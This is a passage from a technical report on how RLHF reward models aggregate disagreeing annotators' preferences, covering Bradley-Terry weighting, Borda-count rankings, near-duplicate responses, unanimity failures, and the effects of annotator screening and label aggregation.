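Siththaranjan and colleagues compare this with least-squares regression on numerical utilities. The regression would converge to the average utility of each response, even with income hidden. To use it, a developer would need trustworthy numbers from each person. Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent ratings, which shows how hard such numbers are to get.

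### Preferences over several features

A reward model learns from many pairs at once, so an annotator's choices about warmth in one pair can affect how much brevity counts in another. Aouad and colleagues derive the rule for a simplified case. Each response x has a list of numerical features φ(x), and annotator i's utility is φ(x)·θ_i, where the vector θ_i records how much that person likes or dislikes each feature. Write X for the difference in features between the two responses in a pair. If X follows a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, and η is the same for everyone and absorbed into θ_i, the pooled reward uses a vector proportional to

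$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\theta_i, \qquad w_i = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\sigma'(X\cdot\theta_i)\big], \qquad \sigma'(t) = \sigma(t)\,[1-\sigma(t)].$$

Average utility would use the same sum with equal weights. The function σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve and also the variance of a choice that goes one way with probability σ(t). It is largest, at 0.25, when the two outcomes are equally likely. An annotator therefore gets less weight the more firm and predictable their choices are.

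The weight w multiplies the annotator's vector θ_i, which is long for a firm annotator, so that annotator's influence depends on the product. The table gives the values for features that vary independently with variance 1, for which w depends only on the length of θ_i.

| Length of θ_i | Weight w_i | Pull (weight × length) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.249 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.207 |
| 3 | 0.115 | 0.345 |
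| 10 | 0.039 | 0.393 |
| Growing without limit | tends to 0 | tends to 0.399 |

As a user's vector grows longer, the size of the product of weight and vector approaches a ceiling of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. For a long vector, X·θ_i has a wide normal distribution with a standard deviation equal to the vector's length, so its density near zero is 1/√(2π) divided by that length. The slope σ′ differs noticeably from zero only when its input is near zero, and the area under it is 1, so the weight approaches that same density. Multiplying by the length leaves 1/√(2π). Aouad and colleagues state that the product tends to zero and conclude that the fit ignores the users who care most strongly, but this calculation doesn't support that.

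Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) reach a similar but more general result in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, which studies how a preference vector affects the choices of a model that follows it, without assuming Gaussian features. They prove that lengthening the vector never weakens its effect in its own direction, and that the effect approaches a limit, in general not zero. In the Gaussian case, this limit is also 0.40. The lay summary of the 2026 conference version of *The Sign Estimator* makes the milder claim that the standard approach can give strong preferences too little influence and weak ones too much. The calculation supports that claim if the standard is average utility. Someone whose vector is a hundred times as long as another person's would count a hundred times as much in the average, but in the pooled fit nobody can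 have even twice the influence of a person whose vector has length 1.

With several features, a strong preference about one can also reduce an annotator's influence over another. In a numerical example from Aouad and colleagues, applied here to Ana and Ben, the features are warmth and brevity, Ana's vector is (2, −1) and Ben's is (0, 1). Ana dislikes brevity exactly as much as Ben likes it, so brevity cancels out and the average vector is (1, 0). But Ana's vector is longer, so her weight is 0.141 and Ben's is 0.207. The pooled vector is therefore proportional to (1, 0.23), and the reward model rewards short answers. Ben chooses only on brevity, but warmth decides most of Ana's choices, so her dislike of brevity shows up in fewer of them.

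It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Aouad and colleagues tested it with 200 "digital twins", language-model personas based on real people's answers to about 500 questions. They asked GPT-4o-mini how likely each persona was to prefer one answer to another, over 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, and fitted a utility vector to each persona. The ordinary pooled fit ranked 11.6% of pairs differently from the personas' average utility. When they increased the variance between personas twelvefold, the share rose to 18.2%. Some of this is sampling error, but an alternative loss, the sign estimator, ranked only 8.2% of pairs differently at the original variance, which suggests that the logistic loss causes part of the problem. The personas are simulations, and real annotators may disagree more sharply or in other ways.

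Wojtowicz and colleagues show that when annotators choose consistently and have fixed shares of the labels, the pooled fit has the same average effect on welfare as letting a randomly drawn annotator decide. In the worst case, this loses almost all the welfare that the best policy could achieve. That worst case requires a small group with a very strong preference opposed by a large majority with a weak one. They did not find this pattern in any of their four data sets of real choices, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. Annotators deciding about kidneys and food mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences but differed in strength. In the language-model data they also disagreed on direction, and the pooled fit left some of the 2,387 annotators worse off than if the model had chosen at random. The policy with the highest average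 utility also left some annotators worse off than random choice, so those losses can't all be blamed on the pooled fit.

### Choice noise as the unit of utility

The reversal from B to A and the ceiling of 0.40 both come from the shape of the logistic curve. A second problem would remain even if the curve were straight. We can infer only the product of decisiveness and utility from a person's choices, so the fit measures each person's preferences in units of that person's own choice noise.

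Some economists have proposed comparing people in this way, using the smallest difference each person can reliably detect as the unit. Psychologists call this a just noticeable difference and often define it as the difference a person judges correctly 75% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator chooses the better response 75% of the time when d = log 3, or 1.10, so one just noticeable difference for annotator i is 1.10/η_i on that person's own utility scale. Francis Edgeworth suggested in 1881 that just perceivable increments of pleasure should count equally for everyone. Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz proposed in 1952 to count how many levels of preference a person can distinguish and to give each step the same weight. Yew-Kwang Ng defended a similar unit in the 1970s, and Rossella Argenziano and Itzhak Gilboa have since derived a weighted sum of utilities in which a person's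 weight rises as their just noticeable difference shrinks.

For weak preferences, the pooled reward model matches this proposal almost exactly. The reward gap is about 1.10 times the average number of just noticeable differences between the two responses, counting those in favour of B as negative. The match gets worse as preferences grow stronger. An annotator with a preference of three just noticeable differences chooses the preferred response at odds of 27 to 1, which is 46 percentage points above an even split. Giving each step equal credit would require 82 points, but the maximum is 50. A developer persuaded by the economists' argument would therefore have reason to accept the pooled fit when preferences are weak, but not when they are strong.

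The usual objection is that a pooled model gives people more weight just because they are better at telling similar texts apart. Suppose Ana edits prose for a living, notices small differences and has η = 2, while Ben doesn't edit and has η = 0.5. Ana prefers draft A by 1 and Ben prefers draft B by 1, on a scale that makes their satisfaction comparable. Their utilities cancel, but Ana chooses A 88% of the time and Ben chooses it 38% of the time, so the pooled fit puts A ahead by 0.53.

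People who perceive more gradations in wine or music may also get more out of them. As a defence of the proposal, this is much less convincing for annotation, where consistency also depends on how fast people read, how well they know the language and how much attention they have left. Liu and colleagues list expertise and attention among the ways in which annotators differ, but neither measures how much a person would suffer from a bad answer. Noise also varies within a person, which a single η per person wouldn't correct for. The wealthy student who rejects the Pell Grant paragraph at a glance may be quite unsure which of two admissions essays is better, though the essay matters more.

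The experiments on personas and real choices do not address this difficulty. Aouad and colleagues recovered each persona's utilities from its choice probabilities, and Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted each participant's utilities to that participant's own choices. Both used as their standard an "average utility" that already measured people in units of their own choice noise. The 11.6% disagreement therefore reflects the curve and the sampling, and excludes any error from mistaking consistent choices for strong preferences.

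Annotators can also choose more consistently on purpose. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under an ordinary pooled fit, an annotator always gains by choosing as though their preferences were stronger than they are. They assume that the training pairs are distributed like the pairs the model will face and that each annotator supplies a fixed share of the labels. To exaggerate, an annotator only has to choose the response they slightly prefer every time instead of most of the time. The ceiling limits what one person can gain, but if everybody exaggerated, the choices would carry no information about strength of preference, and the fit would turn into a head count. In the first example, where B won by 0.077, fully consistent choices would give A 70% of the comparisons.

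### From a small gap to almost every answer

Policy training can turn a small reward gap into a large difference in what users see, as it did with the seven-to-three split over the eulogies. At the exact optimum, the odds that the policy writes A and not B are

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(B)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\lambda}\right) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

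The last step uses the two-response result, that training raises the odds in the annotators' choices to the power 1/λ. A 60/40 split in favour of response A over response B gives odds of 1.5 to 1 and a reward gap of 0.405. If the starting model writes both equally often, training at λ = 0.1 turns this into odds of about 58 to 1, so B appears less than 2% of the time. The starting model can offset some of this. If it wrote A only once for every 99 times it wrote B, the same training would bring A to about 37%.

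At λ = 1 and equal starting odds, the model still gives a minority's preferred answer in proportion to the minority's share of the choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove the comparison with a randomly drawn annotator. It also holds on average for noisy choices if the model answers with the probabilities its pooled reward implies. Under a weak penalty this proportionality no longer holds, and with no penalty only the ranking of the rewards matters.

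If the aim is the highest possible average utility, the policy should always write the response with the higher average. Amplifying the pooled reward with a small λ brings the policy closer to doing so when that reward favours the better response, but takes it further away when the reward has the wrong sign. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, the average reward across types of user is the best target for a single policy, but training towards it requires additional information about the annotators. In the example with utilities multiplied by ten, A leads by 0.055 in pooled reward, although average utility favours B by 0.8. At λ = 1, the policy writes A 51% of the time, so average utility is 0.41 lower than if it always wrote B. The shortfall is 0.51 at λ = 0.1. At λ = 0.01, the policy writes A 99.6% of the time, and the shortfall is nearly the full 0.8.

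Keeping the policy close to the starting model doesn't reliably prevent such losses. Gölz and colleagues study distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves, for people with utilities between 0 and 1 and a shared η. If the policy can move freely, the ordinary pipeline's distortion grows no faster than the square of η. If both the trained policy and the best achievable one must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the starting model, the distortion can grow exponentially with η. These results are for the least favourable population and starting model, so a typical system may do far better.

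A developer who thinks a 60/40 split should remain roughly 60/40 in the model's responses needs a different objective. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim et al., 2026) proposes one that aims to align the policy with groups in proportion to their share of the population. An adjustable version gives up some proportionality to favour the response that beats every other in pairwise comparisons, if there is one. With only two responses and a 60/40 split, that response is the majority's choice, so the adjustment determines how often the other 40% get the answer they preferred.

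## How a pooled model ranks many responses

Adding a third response can change which of the other two the pooled fit ranks higher. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three eulogy drafts A, B, C from best to worst, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone always chooses the draft they rank higher. The table shows how often each draft wins.

| Draft | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
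| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the other drafts, but the pooled fit ranks B first. With A's reward set to 0, B's is 0.31 and C's is −1.24. The fit therefore predicts that annotators choose B over A 58% of the time, but only 40% do. If the starting model writes all three drafts equally often, the optimal policy at λ = 0.1 writes B about 95% of the time. Without C in the data, only the 60/40 split between A and B would remain, and the policy would write A almost every time.

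### Why the order follows average win rates

The last column of the table gives each draft's Borda score, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a similar rule for elections in the eighteenth century. To define it generally, fix a prompt and let D(y) be response y's share of the responses that developers sample for comparison. Write P(y ≻ z) for the probability that a randomly drawn annotator chooses y over z, and count a comparison of y with itself as a tie. The Borda score is

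$$B(y) = \sum_z D(z)\,P(y \succ z).$$

The table leaves out each draft's tie with itself, which doesn't affect the order when all drafts are equally common.

An unrestricted pooled fit ranks responses by this score. "Unrestricted" means that every response can have any reward, whatever rewards the others have, and that there are enough labels to reveal the true win rates. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for responses that developers draw independently from D. The slope of the average loss with respect to r(y) is proportional to

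$$D(y)\sum_z D(z)\,\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - P(y \succ z)\big].$$

At the minimum this slope is zero for every response in the sample, so

$$B(y) = \sum_z D(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

In other words, the average win rate that the fitted model predicts for each response equals the actual one. For draft B, the predicted rates are 58% against A and 82% against C, which average 70%. Replacing r(y) on the right-hand side with a variable t gives a function f(t). Each term increases with t, so f does too. Since f is the same for every response and B(y) = f(r(y)), a response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

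The proof assumes that the loss has a minimum, but it has none if everyone ranks one response first, because the loss keeps falling as that response's reward grows. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on squared rewards, which guarantees a minimum, and prove that the order is still the Borda order when all responses are equally common. The proof also assumes that responses are drawn independently. If developers compare some pairs more often than others, each response has its own version of f, and a response compared mostly with strong ones can get a higher reward than its win rate suggests.

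Ernst Zermelo published the equation between predicted and actual win rates in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry (1952) and Lester Ford (1957) each found it independently, and Henry Daniels and Thomas Jech restated it in later papers. According to Halpern and colleagues, all of them assumed that the results came from a Bradley-Terry model, in which case the Borda order is the order of the true strengths. Lowell Anderson and three co-authors related Zermelo's method to Borda voting in 2009. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to reward models whose annotators disagree. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, by Ali Shirali and colleagues, extends it to direct preference optimization, which raises a response's probability by a larger factor when its Borda score is higher.

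Developers rarely know the win rate for each pair of responses. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, consider a prompt where each pair has exactly one label. Each recorded win rate is then 0 or 1, so the Borda order ranks responses by how many comparisons they won. If one response wins all its comparisons, the fit ranks it first. Xiao and colleagues offer this result as an explanation for why RLHF works in practice even though a response that beats every other by majority vote can lose under Borda.

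But that majority is a single annotator. If a random annotator judges each pair of eulogies, A wins both its comparisons 36% of the time and B wins both of its own 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the fit gives all three the same reward. A reward model that learns from thousands of similar prompts would average over these chance results, which should recover the win rates.

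### Percentiles in place of utilities

The Borda score compares people by where a response stands in each person's own ranking. Suppose again that annotators always choose the response with the higher utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that

$$B(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\big(u_i(y)\big),$$

where F_i(u) is the share of candidate responses whose utility for annotator i is below u, counting ties as half. This is the percentile of y among the candidates. The proof only changes the order of averaging. The Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers y to a random candidate. For one annotator, that probability is the share of candidates below y, and averaging over annotators gives the formula.

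The pooled fit puts everyone on a common scale by using each person's percentiles, so multiplying Ana's utilities by ten has no effect. Setting each person's best response at 1 and worst at 0 would also give a common scale, but it would preserve the relative spacing of the utilities, whereas Borda places a response according to how many candidates lie above and below it.

In the Pell Grant example, suppose there are a hundred candidate answers to a question about paying for college, and a wealthy student finds most of them about equally useful. Adding a paragraph about the grant might make an answer only slightly worse for this student but still drop it below fifty others in their ranking. A low-income student may need that paragraph badly, but adding it can only move the answer past those that ranked above it.

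Even a majority with a lot at stake can lose this way. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value one response at 10 and the rest value it at 0. For a second response, 90% of people value it at 3 and the rest at 1, and everyone values a third at 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in every pair a majority prefers the response with the higher average. The Borda scores, counting each response's tie with itself, are 0.57, 0.60 and 0.33, so the second response wins. Most people value the first response far more than the second, but the Borda score reflects only that they rank it one place higher.

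If a person's utilities for the candidates are roughly normally distributed, the percentile curve is S-shaped, like σ, so it compresses very high and very low utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues think this could be good or bad. The compression hurts low-income students, but the researchers warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

When choices are noisy, each annotator's percentile becomes the average of σ(η_i[u_i(y) − u_i(z)]) over the candidates z. When decisiveness η_i is high, this average is close to the true percentile. If everyone has the same low η, the Borda order is nearly the order of average utility, as it was with two responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two orders are also the same if each person's departures from the average utility of each response are independent across responses and have the same distribution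 for every response, without unusual gaps near zero. This condition fails when people disagree much more about some responses than others.

### How the sampled responses affect the order

A response's percentile depends on which other responses developers sample and how often, so the ranking can change even when the annotators' preferences don't. In the eulogy example, suppose A and B are equally common. B comes first only if C makes up more than 20% of the sampled responses. Below that share, the direct comparison between A and B matters more, and A comes first.

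Shirali and colleagues give an example in which a much smaller change is enough. Half the users value three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average utility, at 5, compared with 4.5 for the first. Annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model with η = 1, and the first two responses are equally common. When the third response's share rises from 0.02 to 0.04, the first response moves above the second in the pooled fit's ranking.

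The switch happens at a share of about 3.7%. This share is small because the first two responses nearly tie in a direct comparison, where the first wins 49.8% of the time. Against the third, the first wins 57.5% of the time and the second 52.0%, so a few comparisons with the third are enough to put the first ahead. The order also depends on decisiveness. When all three responses are equally common, the first is ahead at η = 1, but the second is ahead at η = 0.5. More data would not change these results, because the example already assumes unlimited labels.

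Developers often sample the candidates from the model they are about to train. Each response is then compared most often with the answers that model produces most frequently, so the model's output frequencies influence whose preferences prevail.

Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in Pew Research Center opinion surveys. In one question, Pew asked 5,101 people how likely they were to seriously consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers divided respondents into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and people who leaned to neither party or declined to say (7%), and inferred each group's utility for each answer from how often the group gave it. When all answers were equally likely to be sampled, Borda ranked "not too likely" first, although it was each group's second or third choice. "Not at all likely", the Republicans' first choice and the third group's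 second, had the highest average utility. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability from some answers to others changed which answer Borda ranked first.

In 306 of 1,519 questions (20%) from 19 surveys, some change in sampling could alter the Borda ranking, and in 136 it could alter the winner. In half of those 306 cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking. Borda and average utility agreed on most questions, and Shirali and colleagues suggest this may be because the groups gave similar answers. Survey respondents describe themselves rather than judge what a chatbot should write, so the 20% is at best a rough guide to how often sampling could change the ranking in preference data.

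### Middling and broadly acceptable answers

The Borda count tends to favour responses that few people rank near the bottom. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on simulated choices among responses numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, every annotator's utility for a response equals its number. From 0.8 upwards, half the annotators value the response at twice its number and the other half value it at zero. Average utility therefore equals the response's number across the whole range and is highest at 1. But the Borda score drops at 0.8, from about 0.9 to about 0.45, because half the annotators put the responses above that point at the bottom. The trained model's rewards followed the Borda scores closely.

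Shirali and colleagues give an example about summary length. A third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third value a short summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a long one at 0. The rest value a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries both average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, but the pooled model ranks medium first.

With η = 1, medium summaries win only 50.3% of their comparisons with either alternative, so their reward is only 0.013 higher. This lead would barely affect the policy at λ = 1, but at λ = 0.01 the policy would write medium summaries 64% of the time, given equal starting probabilities. If annotators always followed their preferences, medium summaries would win two comparisons out of three and lead by 0.69. More careful annotators would therefore make the reward model favour medium summaries much more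 strongly.

There is a good argument for this tendency, though. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a consensus or compromise response that no group strongly objects to. In the eulogy example, B is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 40%. If each step in a person's ranking is worth the same, with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for first, second and last place, B averages 1.4 and A averages 1.2. A developer who knows the rankings but not the strength of anyone's preferences has no obvious reason to assume that the majority's step from B to A is larger than the other steps. For a chatbot that must give everyone the same answer, avoiding what many people dislike most may also matter more than pleasing the largest group.

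Halpern and colleagues also report the classic objection that Borda favors bland answers over distinctive ones, which attract both strong support and strong opposition. This is less serious for an answer about a tax form, where an inoffensive tone is suitable, than for a poem, which everyone can find acceptable but disappointing.

Siththaranjan and colleagues note that annotators can also exploit Borda by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who prefer A pretended to rank the drafts A, C, B, the scores would become 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C. A would win because its supporters claimed to prefer C to B, although everyone prefers B to C. Annotators paid to label unrelated prompts have little reason to do this, but an organised group giving feedback on a political topic might do so.

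### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often write the same answer in slightly different words, and the number of versions can change the pooled order. Suppose the sample contains four wordings of eulogy A, one of B and one of C. Annotators choose between wordings of the same draft at random and otherwise vote as before. C is one response in six, below the 20% threshold, so A comes first. If a second wording of C is added, C's share rises to two in seven and B comes first, even though the new wording is no evidence about whether anyone prefers A to B.

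The original three-draft example could arise from duplication if C were a slightly clumsier version of B that everyone ranked just below B. A majority would prefer A to both versions, but B would still win because everyone ranks it above C.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, ask for two things when developers add a near-copy of an existing response. The two versions should get nearly the same reward, and the rewards of all the earlier responses should hardly change. They prove that the standard fit fails this test and propose a weighted loss that passes it:

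$$\mathcal{L}^w(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) + \frac{c}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2.$$

Each response y corresponds to a point in a space where similar responses lie close together. Its weight w(y) is the share of the space closer to y than to any other candidate. Near-copies split a region between them, so each gets a small weight, while a response with no close neighbours gets a large one. The last term is a penalty that keeps the rewards finite, and its strength c can be any positive number.

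If the three eulogies occupy equal regions, each has a total weight of one third however many wordings it has, and B wins with or without the extra wording. In Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang's experiment with neural networks, near-copies changed the output of the standard fit significantly more than that of the weighted fit.

The weighted fit still depends on the candidates, but on how much of the space each one represents rather than how often it occurs. Somebody has to choose that space and decide what counts as close, and a different choice could make A win. The guarantee also assumes that small changes to a response change people's choices only slightly. Two medical answers that differ by the word "not" may be close together in a space built from overall wording, but annotators have good reason to treat them differently. The guarantee also would not cover the clumsier copy of B if everyone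 reliably rejected it, however small the difference.

### Ranking against a unanimous view

If every annotator prefers response y to response z, an unrestricted fit ranks y above z, because y does at least as well as z against every other response and beats z directly, which gives it a higher Borda score. Real reward models are restricted, because the same parameters produce the rewards for all responses to all prompts. Ge, Micha and their co-authors proved that such a model can rank z above y even when every annotator prefers y and the model minimises its loss exactly.

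For example, suppose a reward model gives each eulogy a reward for its style (humorous, plain or formal) and adds the same amount for each typo. Ana prefers humorous to plain to formal, Ben prefers plain to formal to humorous, and Cara prefers formal to humorous to plain. For each of them, a draft's value drops by 1 with each step down their ranking of styles and by 0.1 with each typo. All three judge one pair of drafts for each of four prompts.

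| Prompt | First draft | Second draft | Who chooses the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humorous, two typos | Plain, no typos | Ana and Cara |
| 2 | Plain, two typos | Formal, no typos | Ana and Ben |
| 3 | Formal, two typos | Humorous, no typos | Ben and Cara |
| 4 | Plain, one typo | The same, no typos | Nobody |

In the first three pairs, the majority prefers humorous to plain, plain to formal, and formal to humorous. No set of style rewards can reproduce this cycle, so the fit gives all three styles the same reward. But the winning draft in each of these pairs has two more typos than the losing one, and the fit can raise the winner's predicted win rate by rewarding typos. In the fourth pair, all three annotators rejected the draft with the typo, but a difference of one typo has too little effect to outweigh the other pairs. The best fit adds 0.155 to the reward for each typo and predicts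 that 54% of annotators would choose the draft with the typo in the fourth pair.

The model could have ranked that pair correctly, because equal rewards for the styles and −0.1 for each typo would match the annotators' average utility exactly. It made the error because typos happen to accompany the winning style in the chosen comparisons. Two more unanimous pairs like the fourth would make the typo reward negative. Halpern and colleagues explain the general result the same way. A restricted model must use one set of parameters for every comparison, and it can rank a unanimous pair wrongly to fit differences that occur more often or affect the loss more.

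The theorem covers any reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features. It applies to the logistic loss and a broad class of other convex losses, so replacing the Bradley-Terry curve with another standard one doesn't remove the problem. The theorem also holds when each annotator's own ranking fits such a weighted sum, as in the typo example. But it only shows that the failure occurs for some set of responses and annotators. In the Gaussian case that Aouad and colleagues analysed, the pooled vector is a sum of the annotators' vectors with positive weights. If every annotator's vector favours a response, the sum does too, so the failure can't occur.

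For large networks, the linear proof applies most directly when developers freeze a pretrained language model, which supplies fixed features, and train only a final layer that produces the reward. In many settings developers train the whole network, which can change the features. The network might, for example, learn to separate typos from style. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) proved in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that the failure extends to richer kinds of reward model, so training more than the last layer does not rule it out in principle.

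A network large enough to give every training response its own reward could approach the unrestricted fit on those responses, and so preserve unanimous preferences between them. But during policy training it scores responses it has never seen, and for those it has to use shared parameters. Neither theorem predicts how often a large reward model contradicts a unanimous preference between these new responses. The typo example suggests looking first at flaws that everyone dislikes slightly and that often appear in otherwise popular answers, such as padding in a detailed explanation.

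## How data collection and cleaning change each person's weight

The typo example showed that the choice of comparisons can affect the reward as much as the annotators' opinions do. The choice of annotators and what the developer later does with their answers also matter. A person's weight in the fit depends only on the records in the training data, so every step that adds, drops or repeats a record changes somebody's weight.

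### Recruitment and screening

Public information about recruitment comes mostly from older papers and open data sets. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed what OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba had published about six families of language models, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4. The companies usually described what annotators had to compare, but gave few details about how they selected and trained annotators, chose prompts and filtered the answers. They were least open about recent models. Chalkidis left out Mistral, a French developer, because it had published very little on the subject. For its Mixtral model, Mistral disclosed little more than that it had used direct preference optimization on "a paired feedback dataset".

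Four projects disclosed more. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the annotators for InstructGPT, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes those for an early Anthropic assistant. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) present open data sets from the chip company NVIDIA. The kappa values in the table are a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

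| Data | Annotators | Agreement | Screening and filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 contractors | 73% with each other | Screening test |
| Early Anthropic assistant | About 20 people supplied roughly 80% of the data when the company reviewed them | 63% with researchers | Checks of writing; no weakest preferences |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 3–5 per comparison | Kappa 0.49 before filtering, 0.88 after | No outlying answers or disputed pairs |
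| HelpSteer3-Preference | Over 6,400 from 77 countries, 3–5 per comparison | Kappa 0.89 after filtering | The same, plus entry requirements for specialist tasks |

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, lists two standard tests for annotators: how often they agree with each other, and how often they agree with experts. Such a test can change whose preferences are counted before any training pair is labelled, even if the groups' average scores differ only slightly. Suppose 60% of applicants would always choose eulogy A, with the joke, and 40% would always choose B. The developers share the first group's taste, so on a test of 20 comparisons its members agree with them 80% of the time on average, and the others 70% of the time. If the pass mark is 15, 80% of the first group pass but only 42% of the second. The second group's share falls from 40% of applicants to 26% of the people hired, and the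 reward gap in favour of A rises from 0.41 to 1.06.

Screening doesn't always produce a more uniform group. Ouyang and colleagues also hired annotators who had not taken the screening test, and did not use their labels for training. The unscreened annotators agreed with each other 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened annotators. Both groups came from the same vendors, though, so any selection by the vendors had already affected both.

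Bai and colleagues screened crowdworkers by their writing and ignored which responses they preferred. They conjectured that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges. The crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues called poor. Screening by writing excludes fewer people who disagree with the company than screening by agreement does, but it probably favours those who write confidently in English.

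### Labels per person

Each label adds one term to the loss. If annotator i supplies n_i labels for a pair and chooses A with probability σ(d_i), then A's win rate is

$$p = \frac{\sum_i n_i\,\sigma(d_i)}{\sum_i n_i}.$$

Someone who supplies 80% of the labels therefore has 80% of the influence. In the Anthropic project, about 20 people together supplied 80% of the labels, or 4% each on average. If another 180 people had supplied the remaining 20% in equal parts, each of the 20 would have had, on average, as much influence as 36 of the others.

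A developer can summarise this imbalance by squaring the total number of labels and dividing by the sum of the squares of each person's label count. If everyone supplies the same number of labels, the result is the number of people. In the example it is 31, so the 200 annotators protect against individual quirks only about as well as 31 people with equal shares would.

Dividing the weight of each label by the number of labels its annotator supplied gives every annotator the same total weight. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues used this kind of average to check their measurements of inconsistency, so that prolific annotators would not dominate. Their results changed by less than one point in each category. In a reward model, equal weights increase the effect of random errors, because the fit then relies heavily on the few labels from occasional annotators.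 If the 200 people supplied 100,000 labels in all, random errors would affect the equalised fit about as much as a fit to 25,000 equally weighted labels. That loss of precision may be acceptable if the annotators are casting votes, but hardly if they are checking medicine doses.

Large pools reduce the problem but don't remove it. HelpSteer3-Preference contains about 20 to 30 labels per annotator on average. PRISM, a data set from 2024, has 1,500 participants in 75 countries. Among the participants that *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) analysed, the number of ratings per person ranged from 6 to 144, so the most active participant had 24 times the influence of the least active.

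Published agreement rates can also give more weight to prolific annotators. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) estimated that their annotators agreed with researchers 73% of the time. They weighted each person's rate by the number of labels they supplied, so the figure describes a typical label rather than a typical annotator.

### Which people judge which prompts

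An annotator who supplies a small share of the overall data can still decide what the reward model learns about one subject. In the Anthropic project, people wrote their own messages to the model and then chose between its replies, so someone who often asked about religion would have supplied many of the judgements about religious answers.

HelpSteer3-Preference used different pools of annotators for different kinds of task. Scale AI, a labelling company, recruited people with relevant degrees for science questions and people with software experience for programming. Another company, Translated, recruited fluent speakers for prompts in other languages. This changed which countries the annotators came from.

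| Country | General prompts | Programming | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 57.3% | 25.3% | 5.6% |
| United Kingdom | 16.9% | 3.4% | 4.2% |
| India | 2.8% | 19.9% | 0.2% |
| Egypt | under 0.05% | 15.4% | – |
| China | – | – | 12.9% |

Programmers are the right people to judge whether code works. But the instructions also asked them to consider comments and coding style, where conventions differ. A shared reward model can apply preferences learnt from one pool to answers for another.

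Wang and colleagues found that models trained on different parts of the data preferred different answers. They tested one model trained on the English parts and another trained on the multilingual part, using pairs that contained a correct answer and a subtly wrong one. When both answers were short, each model chose the correct one about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer was longer, the English model's accuracy fell to 60% and the multilingual model's to 78%. The prompts and instructions also differed, so the annotators may not have caused the difference. A model trained on all the parts scored 78.5% on this benchmark, below both separate models, which scored 79.9% and 82.4%.

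### Cleaning a 60/40 split

Developers often collect several labels for the same pair and combine them before training. Suppose each annotator is a random draw from a population in which 60% choose A and 40% choose B. The table shows how four ways of preparing the labels affect the fitted reward.

| Labels used for training | Share that favour A | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| All raw labels | 60.0% | 0.41 |
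| Majority of three | 64.8% | 0.61 |
| Majority of five | 68.3% | 0.77 |
| Unanimous groups of three only | 77.1% | 1.22 |

With three annotators, A gets the majority label if all three choose it (21.6% of the time) or exactly two do (43.2%). The developer then records 64.8% support for A, and the 40% of the population who prefer B are represented by only 35.2% of the labels. Adding annotators makes the majority label more likely to be A, so the reward gap between A and B keeps growing. If the developer used every label separately, adding more would leave the gap at 0.41.

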